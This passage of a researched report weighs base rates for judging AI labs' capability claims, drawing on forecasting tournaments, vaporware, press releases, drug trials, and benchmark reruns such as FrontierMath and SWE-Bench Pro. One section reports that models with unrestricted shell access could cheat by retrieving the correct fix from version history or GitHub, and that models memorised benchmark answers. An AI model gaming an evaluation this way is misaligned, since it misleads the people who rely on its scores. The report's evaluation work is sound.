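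The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging several estimates, and common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years, by 6% to 12%. These scores add up the errors for both "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2. In the second year they were 0.34 with training and 0.39 without.

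The random assignment makes this good evidence that the training helped, but it does not show that learning about base rates was the reason. In the first year, some volunteers took a different course on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases. They improved by 11%, compared with 10% for those who learned about base rates.

In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used. After adjusting for question difficulty, forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked had an average score of 0.17, against 0.49 for untrained forecasters (lower is better). The gap is large, but forecasters chose when to tick the box, and they may have done so mostly on questions with an obvious and reliable record of past cases. They ticked it for only 580 of 6,714 explanations.

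Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed forecasters' written explanations rather than the boxes they ticked. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, and another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognise explanations that, like the second, refer to past events, and ran it on two sets of forecasts.

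In the first set, from 485 paid online workers, people who used comparison classes more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In the second, from the Good Judgment Project, the correlation was 0.32, higher than for any other measured feature of the writing. Use of comparison classes therefore accounts for about 3% of the differences in accuracy in the first set and 10% in the second. The program looks for words such as "average", "last" and "year", so it can detect that someone mentioned a record but not whether they chose a sensible one. Self-reports agreed poorly with the program's results, which is another reason to discount the tick boxes.

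In the Good Judgment Project data, working in a team helped about twice as much as training. Nearly all the questions were about politics, economics or similar subjects. In the 2019 tournament, 15 of the 399 questions were about technology.

### How forecasters underestimated AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across those 38 questions, and both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public.

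They did badly on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
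| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters, who had the best general record, were further off than the experts. The same advances in language models contributed to all four misses, so the misses are not independent, and events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 9% chance sometimes happen. But an error this large matters when judging a lab's announcement. When the Olympiad result was announced in July 2025, someone who still gave it the superforecasters' 2.3% chance would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 42 to reach 50%. Someone who gave it the experts' 8.6% would have needed a ratio of about 11.

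Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress. In the same tournament, both groups were too hopeful about clean energy. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general rule of adjusting forecasts toward faster progress would have made these forecasts worse.

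The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025 it asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters about AI and science, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. This forecast does not show how much progress the experts expected in the next year or two, but a later survey asked about a much nearer date.

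The survey of April and May 2026 asked about time horizons. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

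Calibrated forecasters do revise their estimates, but their revisions should average out to about zero, because they should already have made any change they could foresee. Revisions about AI have mostly gone one way:

- Between two surveys of AI researchers, one published in 2018 and one carried out in 2023, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).
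- In the nine months to spring 2026, the institute's experts and superforecasters both raised their ratings of how much AI will matter by 2040.
- In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because of new METR data.

These forecasts share much of their evidence, so they may all be reacting to the same few events. Forecasters have also long tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year, which could explain part of the shift in the researchers' surveys.

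### Extending the trend

A base rate describes the level of something in the past. When that level is changing, a forecaster can extend the trend instead. This method, trend extrapolation, is still an outside view because it treats year-to-year changes as the past cases and ignores the details of the new case.

Suppose outsiders check 20 lab claims a year, and 8, 10, 12 and 14 of them hold up in four successive years. Pooling the years gives 44 out of 80, or 55%. Extending a straight line through the four yearly rates gives a forecast of 80% for the fifth year. If the trend is real, the pooled figure is 25 points too low, and its 95% range of 44% to 66% is misleadingly narrow because it excludes the true rate. The range around the straight line's forecast is far wider, from the low 50s to 100%, because a slope estimated from four noisy points is uncertain. Extrapolation removes much of the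 bias caused by a changing rate, but it adds noise.

The straight line also reaches 100% two years later, which is absurd for a rate of this kind. Extending the trend in the odds avoids that. The odds of a claim holding up grew by about half each year, from 0.67 to 2.33. If that growth continues, the next three rates are 78%, 84% and 89%.

Simple forecasting rules are hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. One reason is that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well.

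AI is a harder test of forecasting from past cases. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Most of the forecasters worked in AI and expected very rapid progress. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). It was too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual). Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations people had given for their Cybench forecasts and thought the median was too low partly because forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend.

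But extending the trend would not have produced an accurate revenue forecast. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure. Many expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

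Fitting a trend also requires choosing a period, which raises the reference class problem again. The experts on the institute's panel forecast that the time horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, 2.4 doublings short of that, so their forecast implied that each doubling would take at least a year and a half. The record then doubled in a single measurement. A trend fitted to the last two points will predict extremely fast growth, while one fitted to the last five years may miss an acceleration.

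### When to trust a base rate

How much a forecast should rely on a base rate depends on whether the past cases resemble the new one, their outcomes are known, nobody chose them because of their outcomes, and the rate is stable.

Requiring past cases to be more similar leaves fewer of them to forecast from. A study of 52 projects in the Cranfield review found that classes based on more shared properties gave more accurate forecasts, but that the results became less reliable as the classes shrank. Where no close match exists, a forecaster can look for cases that are difficult for the same reason. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so one group of researchers proposed estimating the cost of one from projects of similar novelty and complexity. For a lab's score on a new benchmark, the equivalent would be early scores on other new benchmarks.

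Unknown outcomes are a more serious problem for AI claims than for railways, because a finished railway has a final cost, while most published model scores have never been retested. An unchecked claim should count as neither true nor false. Counting it as true because nobody has disputed it would inflate the success rate.

Leaving out unchecked claims is safe only if whether a claim gets checked is unrelated to whether it is true. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true. If outsiders publish their checks for 60% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones, because negative results are awkward to publish, the public record shows 42 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 88%. If journalists mainly pursue failures, and the record covers 10% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, it shows 7 successes and 18 failures, or 28%. Kahneman's expert avoided this error by counting the groups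 that had given up. If he had remembered only the curricula that reached schools, he would have said seven to ten years and missed the 40% chance of producing no curriculum.

A quick way to test whether a reference class is stable is to split it by date. In the invented record of 80 claims, 45% held up in the first two years and 65% in the last two. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100, so a careful forecaster would give the recent years more weight and widen the forecast's range. When Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts up to 25 years ahead in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, they chose variables that rarely change, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance".

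Using a rate can also change it. Cantarelli and colleagues report a concern that sponsors may submit lower estimates if they know a funder will add 40% to any estimate. The correction would then be too small, and each such project would further distort the reference class when it was added.

The credibility of a capability claim depends on how often AI reaches a given level of difficulty and how often labs report their results accurately, and both rates may be changing. The forecasting errors of 2022 concern the first rate. When progress is rapid, how unlikely a claim looks is a poor reason to reject it, but rapid progress is little evidence about whether the lab ran its test fairly. An outsider who doubts a score because no model has come close before is relying on the first rate, which is the less stable of the two.

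## How often do technology companies overstate what they announce?

Researchers outside AI have been measuring the accuracy of announcements for decades. Marketing scholars have counted software products that shipped late, and investors have looked back at technologies that once seemed promising. Medical researchers have compared press releases with the papers behind them, and company-funded drug trials with other trials. These groups counted different things as failures, so a failure rate that suits a lab's promise to release a model by spring may be useless for judging a benchmark score.

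### Software that arrives late

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 key software products that firms announced before release between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% came out more than three months late. The software industry uses the term "vaporware" for products announced long before they go on sale, some of which are never released.

Bayus and his colleagues thought that some firms do this on purpose. An early announcement may persuade a rival to drop a competing product, and how seriously the rival takes it depends partly on what the product would cost the firm to develop. Firms also have honest reasons to announce early, as Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004) explain in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* Customers and partners get time to prepare, and investors learn what is coming. But announcing early can also hurt a firm. Osborne Computer announced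 its next machine too soon, lost its income from existing models, and filed for bankruptcy.

Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, modelled the decision mathematically. An established firm and a possible rival each have a private estimate of how big the market for a new product will be, and each tries to guess what the other knows. The firm's best policy depends on how well it can forecast the market and how much it gains from telling customers early:

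- If it forecasts badly and gains little, it announces products that it may have no intention of building, to keep the rival out.
- If it forecasts well and gains little, it keeps quiet even about products it is building, so that the rival thinks the market is poor.
- If it forecasts well and gains a lot, it tells the truth, even if nobody would punish a lie.

The model implies that the rate of false announcements should differ between firms in the same industry, though it gives no figure for that rate. It also implies that a count of announcements leaves out products that firms kept secret.

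Wu and colleagues surveyed marketing managers in computer hardware, software and telecommunications about their most recent early announcement. Of 113 products, 80 (71%) missed the announced date, by an average of 9.3 weeks and a range of one week to 52. These figures imply that at most 48 of the 113 products (42%) were more than three months late, and the real number was probably much lower. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on how late a product must be to count as a failure. Only 16% of the managers replied, and they were reporting their own delays.

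Delays were longer when a firm announced a product to pre-empt or answer a competitor, and when the product was more innovative. Both conditions apply to many AI launches. Delays were shorter at firms that dominated their markets, though the evidence for this was weaker.

A cancelled product is closer to a false claim than a late one, which may still do everything the firm promised. Wu and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, more than 30% of which were cancelled, but the survey covered software projects in general rather than announced products. These figures are useful for judging a lab's promise to release something by a certain date. They have little bearing on a benchmark score, because the model already exists and the test is over when the lab publishes the score.

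### Technologies on the hype cycle

Since 1995 the research firm Gartner has published an annual chart called the hype cycle. It places new technologies along a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises slowly to everyday use.

Michael Mullany, an investor who had marketed software for VMware and Netscape, could find no retrospective of these charts, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, according to a summary by TechRecipe, and Mullany found that only a few, such as cloud computing and electronic ink, had developed roughly as the curve predicts. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well."

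The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both estimates describe the same technologies, about half fell into the trough and about 30% stayed there. Someone could therefore cite the article for a failure rate of 80%, 60% or 30%. Judging which technologies followed the cycle is also subjective. Mullany counted cloud computing among the few that did, while The Economist gave it as an example of one that did not.

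Gartner's hype cycle chart was never based on a count of past technologies. The technology writer David Gerard traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who admitted that he had not quantified his observation. Gerard also notes that Gartner drops some technologies from later charts without explanation, and that smartphones first appeared on the chart in 2006, already past the trough. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies. *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature and listed flaws in how Gartner gathers its information.

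Even if the hype cycle were reliable, it would be a poor reference class for lab claims, because it tracks the mood around a whole technology over many years. A technology can disappoint investors even if every company selling it described its product accurately. The mood can also mislead people about the technology itself. In 2024, when The Economist was writing, a US Census Bureau survey found that 5.1% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year. By December 2026 the bureau put the share of businesses using AI at a quarter, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of use.

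### Press releases and the papers behind them

Universities also announce results, and outsiders can compare those announcements with the evidence. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared each of 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the peer-reviewed paper it described.

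The researchers rated the wording of papers and press releases on scales. The scale for studies that had found only a correlation had seven steps, with "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" low on it and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" at the top. They counted a press release as exaggerated if its main claim was higher on the scale than the paper's. Of the releases about correlations, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Of the releases in which advice was at issue, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper did. Of the releases about studies of animals, cells or simulations, 36% overstated how far the results applied to humans.

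Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The rates of exaggeration were 27% for causal claims, 51% for advice and 21% for stretching results to humans. The last rate may have fallen because the universities had since promised to be open about animal research. The advice figure is doubtful because of how the researchers defined exaggeration. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer adds a warning not to eat too much, the release counts as exaggerated because the paper contained no such warning.

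These rates can also change once people know about them. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported that universities' press releases overstated causes less often after the first study.

A lab's launch post relates to its system card roughly as a press release relates to a paper, and a reader can compare the post with the card without access to the model. That makes press releases a reasonable reference class for headline claims. But this method takes the paper as the standard, so it misses any exaggeration that a press release repeats from the paper. Sumner and colleagues thought their figures were probably too low for this reason. Similarly, a headline may match the system card and still be wrong because the lab ran a poor test. Universities also have less to gain from a press release than a company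 has from a product launch, which is another reason to expect a higher rate of overstatement among labs.

### Drug trials and who paid for them

Of these cases, a company-funded drug trial is the most similar to a lab's benchmark table. The seller tests its own product, chooses the comparison drug and its dose, and has a say in what gets published. The company reports a measurement it has already made, which most readers cannot repeat.

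In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). For example, if 60% of the other studies reported favourable results, about 76% of company-funded ones would.

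A ratio like this gives a rough failure rate. If a group of company-funded studies produces 127 favourable results, the same number of independent studies would produce 100. The excess is 27 of the 127 favourable results, or 21%. For any ratio r, the excess share is 1 − 1/r. The confidence intervals put this share between 15% and 27% for results and between 16% and 34% for conclusions. This assumes that companies and independent researchers test equally good products, and that the independent studies are unbiased.

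The first assumption is questionable. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* reports positive outcomes in 85% of trials funded by industry, 72% of those funded by nonprofits and similar bodies, and 50% of those funded by government. But the industry trials tended to be at a later stage of testing, when researchers already had good reason to think the drug worked.

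Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same two psychiatric drugs with different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials paid for solely by Effexor's maker, and in one of three others, according to ScienceBlog. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 12 times in 100, so this pair alone is weak evidence. But Oostrom's first analysis covered 509 trials, and across the drug pairs she studied, a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Visible differences between the trials did not explain the gap. Unpublished trials accounted for an important part of it, and she suggests that registering trials in advance may help. An AI lab could similarly name its benchmarks before it runs them.

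Direct comparisons with a rival product deserve particular caution. Industry-sponsored studies that compared two drugs most often favoured the sponsor's own, Lundh told UCSF for *Industry funding changes study results, research shows* (2012). The title of a paper on antipsychotic drugs, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, describes results that no single ranking could produce. Similarly, the tables in AI labs' launch posts tend to show each lab's own model ahead.

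Favourable results can be so common in company-funded trials that they carry little information. Among the most cited trials of 2019 to 2022, 279 of the 303 funded by industry alone (92%) favoured the sponsor, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. If only half of those products were really better, at least 84% of the others must also have had favourable results, and a favourable result would be at most 1.2 times as likely for a better product as for one that was not. The true share of better products may well be higher than half, since companies drop most weak ones before that stage. Results were less lopsided in 192 trials that compared one cholesterol drug with another, about half of which disclosed industry funding. Of these, 49% favoured the drug being tested, 15% favoured its competitor and the rest favoured neither, according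 to *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*.

Lundh also found that company-funded studies were less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83. If 90% of independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, only about 75% of company-funded ones would. A lab's headline claim can differ from its specific claims in the same way. The company-funded studies did as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug), so a careful-looking methods section is weak evidence that a sponsor has not tilted the comparison.

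Drug companies must register trials and have regulators review a drug before it goes on sale. Labs mostly do not face such rules, so they have more room to choose flattering conditions. But once a model is on sale, outsiders can rerun a public benchmark for far less money than a clinical trial. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

### Famous failures and unnoticed exaggeration

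Many people judge technology companies by the scandals they remember, such as Theranos. The company claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger, and a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of fraud in 2022. The case shows that a well-funded company can make false claims for years, but people remember it because it was extreme, so it doesn't show how common such claims are.

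Suppose that companies make 1,000 announcements, of which 700 are accurate, 290 are mildly exaggerated and 10 end in scandal. If both exaggerations and scandals count as failures, the true failure rate is 30%. Someone who remembers every scandal and one in a hundred of the other announcements will recall about 20 cases, 13 of them failures, and put the rate at 65%. Someone else assumes that every announcement is accurate unless they hear otherwise. If they hear about all the scandals and a tenth of the exaggerations, they will count 39 failures in 1,000, or about 4%.

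The second error may be more common, because mild exaggeration attracts little attention. When a press release in Sumner and colleagues' sample exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did the same, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. A search of the news would therefore not have revealed the exaggeration.

Mullany, whom Gerard quotes, thought that people believe in the hype cycle partly because successful technologies surround them and failed ones are easy to forget. A person may therefore trust technologies too much while being too suspicious of companies.

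### Which rate for which claim

The outside figures support a rough range for some kinds of lab claim:

| Lab's claim | Closest outside record | Failure rate there |
|---|---|---|
| A release date | Software announced in advance | 47% more than three months late; 71% late at all |
| A headline drawn from a measured result | University press releases | 21% to 51% worded more strongly than the paper |
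| The lab's own comparison with rivals | Company-funded drug trials | 15% to 34% of favourable findings in excess of the independent rate |
| A score under a stated setup | None | Needs evidence from reruns of AI benchmarks |
| A prediction that a technology will transform an industry | Hype cycles | No usable rate |

A reader with no other information could therefore start with an estimate between 65% and 85% for a lab's claim to have beaten a rival, and between 50% and 80% for a headline. The true rate for labs could lie outside these ranges, because universities and drug companies differ from labs in several ways, some of which would raise the rate and others lower it. A starting estimate of 10% or 99% for either kind of claim would need a reason specific to the lab or the test.

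Averaging the rows to get a general rate of technology hype would be a mistake. A late release, an overstated press release and a flattering drug trial are different kinds of failure, and the average would depend on how many of each the researchers happened to study. Whether a company ships on time may not predict whether it reports its test scores accurately.

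## How often do AI labs' claims hold up, by kind of claim?

Press releases and drug trials don't provide a failure rate for benchmark scores, the most common AI claim. Several organisations have rerun labs' tests, and mathematicians have checked labs' proofs. Their results support a rough failure rate for two kinds of claim, but nobody has counted failures for the other kinds.

### Scores that outsiders reran

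Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond with the score from its own runs. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
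| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The other seven scores were the developers' own claims.

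The test could only have caught large exaggerations, and a lab that added two points to every score would have passed. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move a score, was 2 to 3 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant.

Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's. If a lab's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, six or more would be higher about 14% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of inflation. Without Mistral, the average gap is 1.1 points with a standard error of about 1.0, so the average overstatement on GPQA could be anything from zero to about 3 points. Epoch AI's standard errors are roughly what you get by treating the 198 questions as a random draw from a larger pool. Since Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, a test designed for scores on the same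 questions could probably detect smaller gaps.

GPQA is one of the easier benchmarks to reproduce, because the model only has to read a question and pick an answer. Epoch AI also tested only one model per developer, and outsiders are most likely to check a developer's best model. The result may not hold for a developer's weaker models or for tests in which a model works through a long task with tools.

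### Why two honest scores can differ

Other data seem to contradict Epoch AI's. Few of the scores that Reuel and colleagues collected for *Evaluation Cards* were reported by more than one organisation, but where different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons (52%).

When only one party had reported a score, that party was usually not the lab. Cases with only the lab's score made up 15.1% of the results on agentic benchmarks (tests of multi-step tasks with tools), 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The 52% also depends on the denominator. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, Reuel and colleagues found that 7.2% diverged by more than 5%.

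Even the higher figure doesn't measure how often labs inflate their scores. Reuel and colleagues applied the same 5% threshold to every benchmark and ignored random error. If two organisations test a model honestly, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.5 points, so they will disagree by more than 5 points about 16% of the time. Test setups may also differ. An outsider may get a lower score because the lab chose flattering conditions, or because the outsider didn't know how to get the best out of the model.

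In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, measured how much the setup matters on a coding benchmark. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks in which a model must change real software and pass hidden tests. CAIS ran every model with the same bare command-line software, and also ran OpenAI's models with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

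| Model | Developer's score | CAIS, with Codex | CAIS, uniform setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | not run | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | not run | 51.4% |

Only two of the five scores came within 5 points of the developer's figure in the uniform setup, but all five did when OpenAI's models were run with Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in CAIS's test than in Anthropic's, the opposite of what we would expect if Anthropic had inflated its score.

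CAIS also found that some setups let a model cheat. A model with unrestricted command-line access could look up the correct fix in the project's version history or download it from GitHub. CAIS blocked both before its own runs. A lab that didn't would report a higher score, even if no one intended to mislead.

### Self-reported and independent scores on SWE-Bench Pro

By mid-2026 the gap on this benchmark looked much wider, though much of it could come from comparing a newer model with an older one. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, compares the 80.0% its developer reported for Claude Fable 5 with a best score of about 59% to 61% in runs by Scale AI, which released the benchmark. Scale had not yet tested the flagship models of June 2026, including Fable 5.

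The benchmark itself had problems that rerunning it would not reveal. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision marked 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete solutions. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

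In eight months, the best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 passes. To reach that score, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass at least 56 broken ones if the agents' count of broken tasks is right, and at least 105 if the engineers' count is. Lenient tests may explain some of those passes. Memorised answers may explain others, since OpenAI had found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of an earlier version of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified. A lab can therefore report an accurate score that overstates how well its model repairs software, and an outsider who repeats the test will get the same misleading score.

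### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a score began on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, was shocked and expected o3 to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad.

On the same day, Epoch AI added a footnote to its benchmark paper thanking OpenAI for its support. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they had not known of OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except those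 to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the relationship. It had asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Glazer thought the company had reported its score accurately, but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until Epoch AI had run its own test. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. But it could have done so without anyone noticing because it owned the problems and had most of the answers, which readers of the announcement did not know.

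Epoch AI published its test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%. Three differences could account for the gap:

- **The model.** OpenAI had tested a pre-release version, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* noted. The ARC Prize Foundation also found that the released o3 did significantly worse on its reasoning tests than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.
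- **The computing budget.** Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had far more computing time for each problem. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported.
- **The test.** Epoch AI had changed the set of problems since December.

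Whether the claim was true depends on the rule used to judge it. If the model that customers could buy had to score at least 20%, the claim was false. If some version of o3 had to score 25.2% with a very large computing budget, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the claim was true, because nobody outside had that version. The December score should count as neither a success nor a proven fabrication, but it misled the many readers who took it as a description of the coming product.

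The pattern recurred with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when it could run Python code, but Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer later explained that OpenAI had run the model with far longer reasoning than users could get.

The score also misled people about what the model could do in mathematics. A former Olympiad silver medallist who tried o3-mini wrote in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that it did somewhat worse on school competition problems than he had at about fifteen. He suspected the format was the main reason. FrontierMath problems have answers a computer can check, such as a number, while Olympiad problems require proofs. Glazer's expectation was wrong for that generation of models, but other models reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad seven months after OpenAI's announcement.

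### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the launch post, which Willison reproduced, Meta called Llama 4 Maverick "the best multimodal model in its class" and said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. On that website, people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed chatbots, and the votes are used to calculate Elo ratings. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

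Users soon noticed that the model they could download lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. It said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that the leaderboard model was "customized" to please human voters. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the ordinary version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested it.

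The post described the 1417 rating accurately and included the word "experimental", but it put one model's rating in a sentence about another. Maverick is one of the eight models in Epoch AI's comparison, where its GPQA score held up to within 2.8 points. One launch can include both a sound score and a misleading one, so a single verdict on whether "the Llama 4 claims" were true would hide the difference.

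### Leads over rivals, and headlines

Nobody has counted how often a lab's claimed lead over its rivals holds up in a fair rerun, but one study looked at how labs make the comparison. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eight reports reran the rival models under one setup, while 22 copied rivals' scores from elsewhere. Only 8 contained any third-party evaluation. Two AI models classified the reports and a third settled disagreements, so individual entries may be wrong, but the two agreed well on these questions. The sample excluded closed models such as GPT and Claude.

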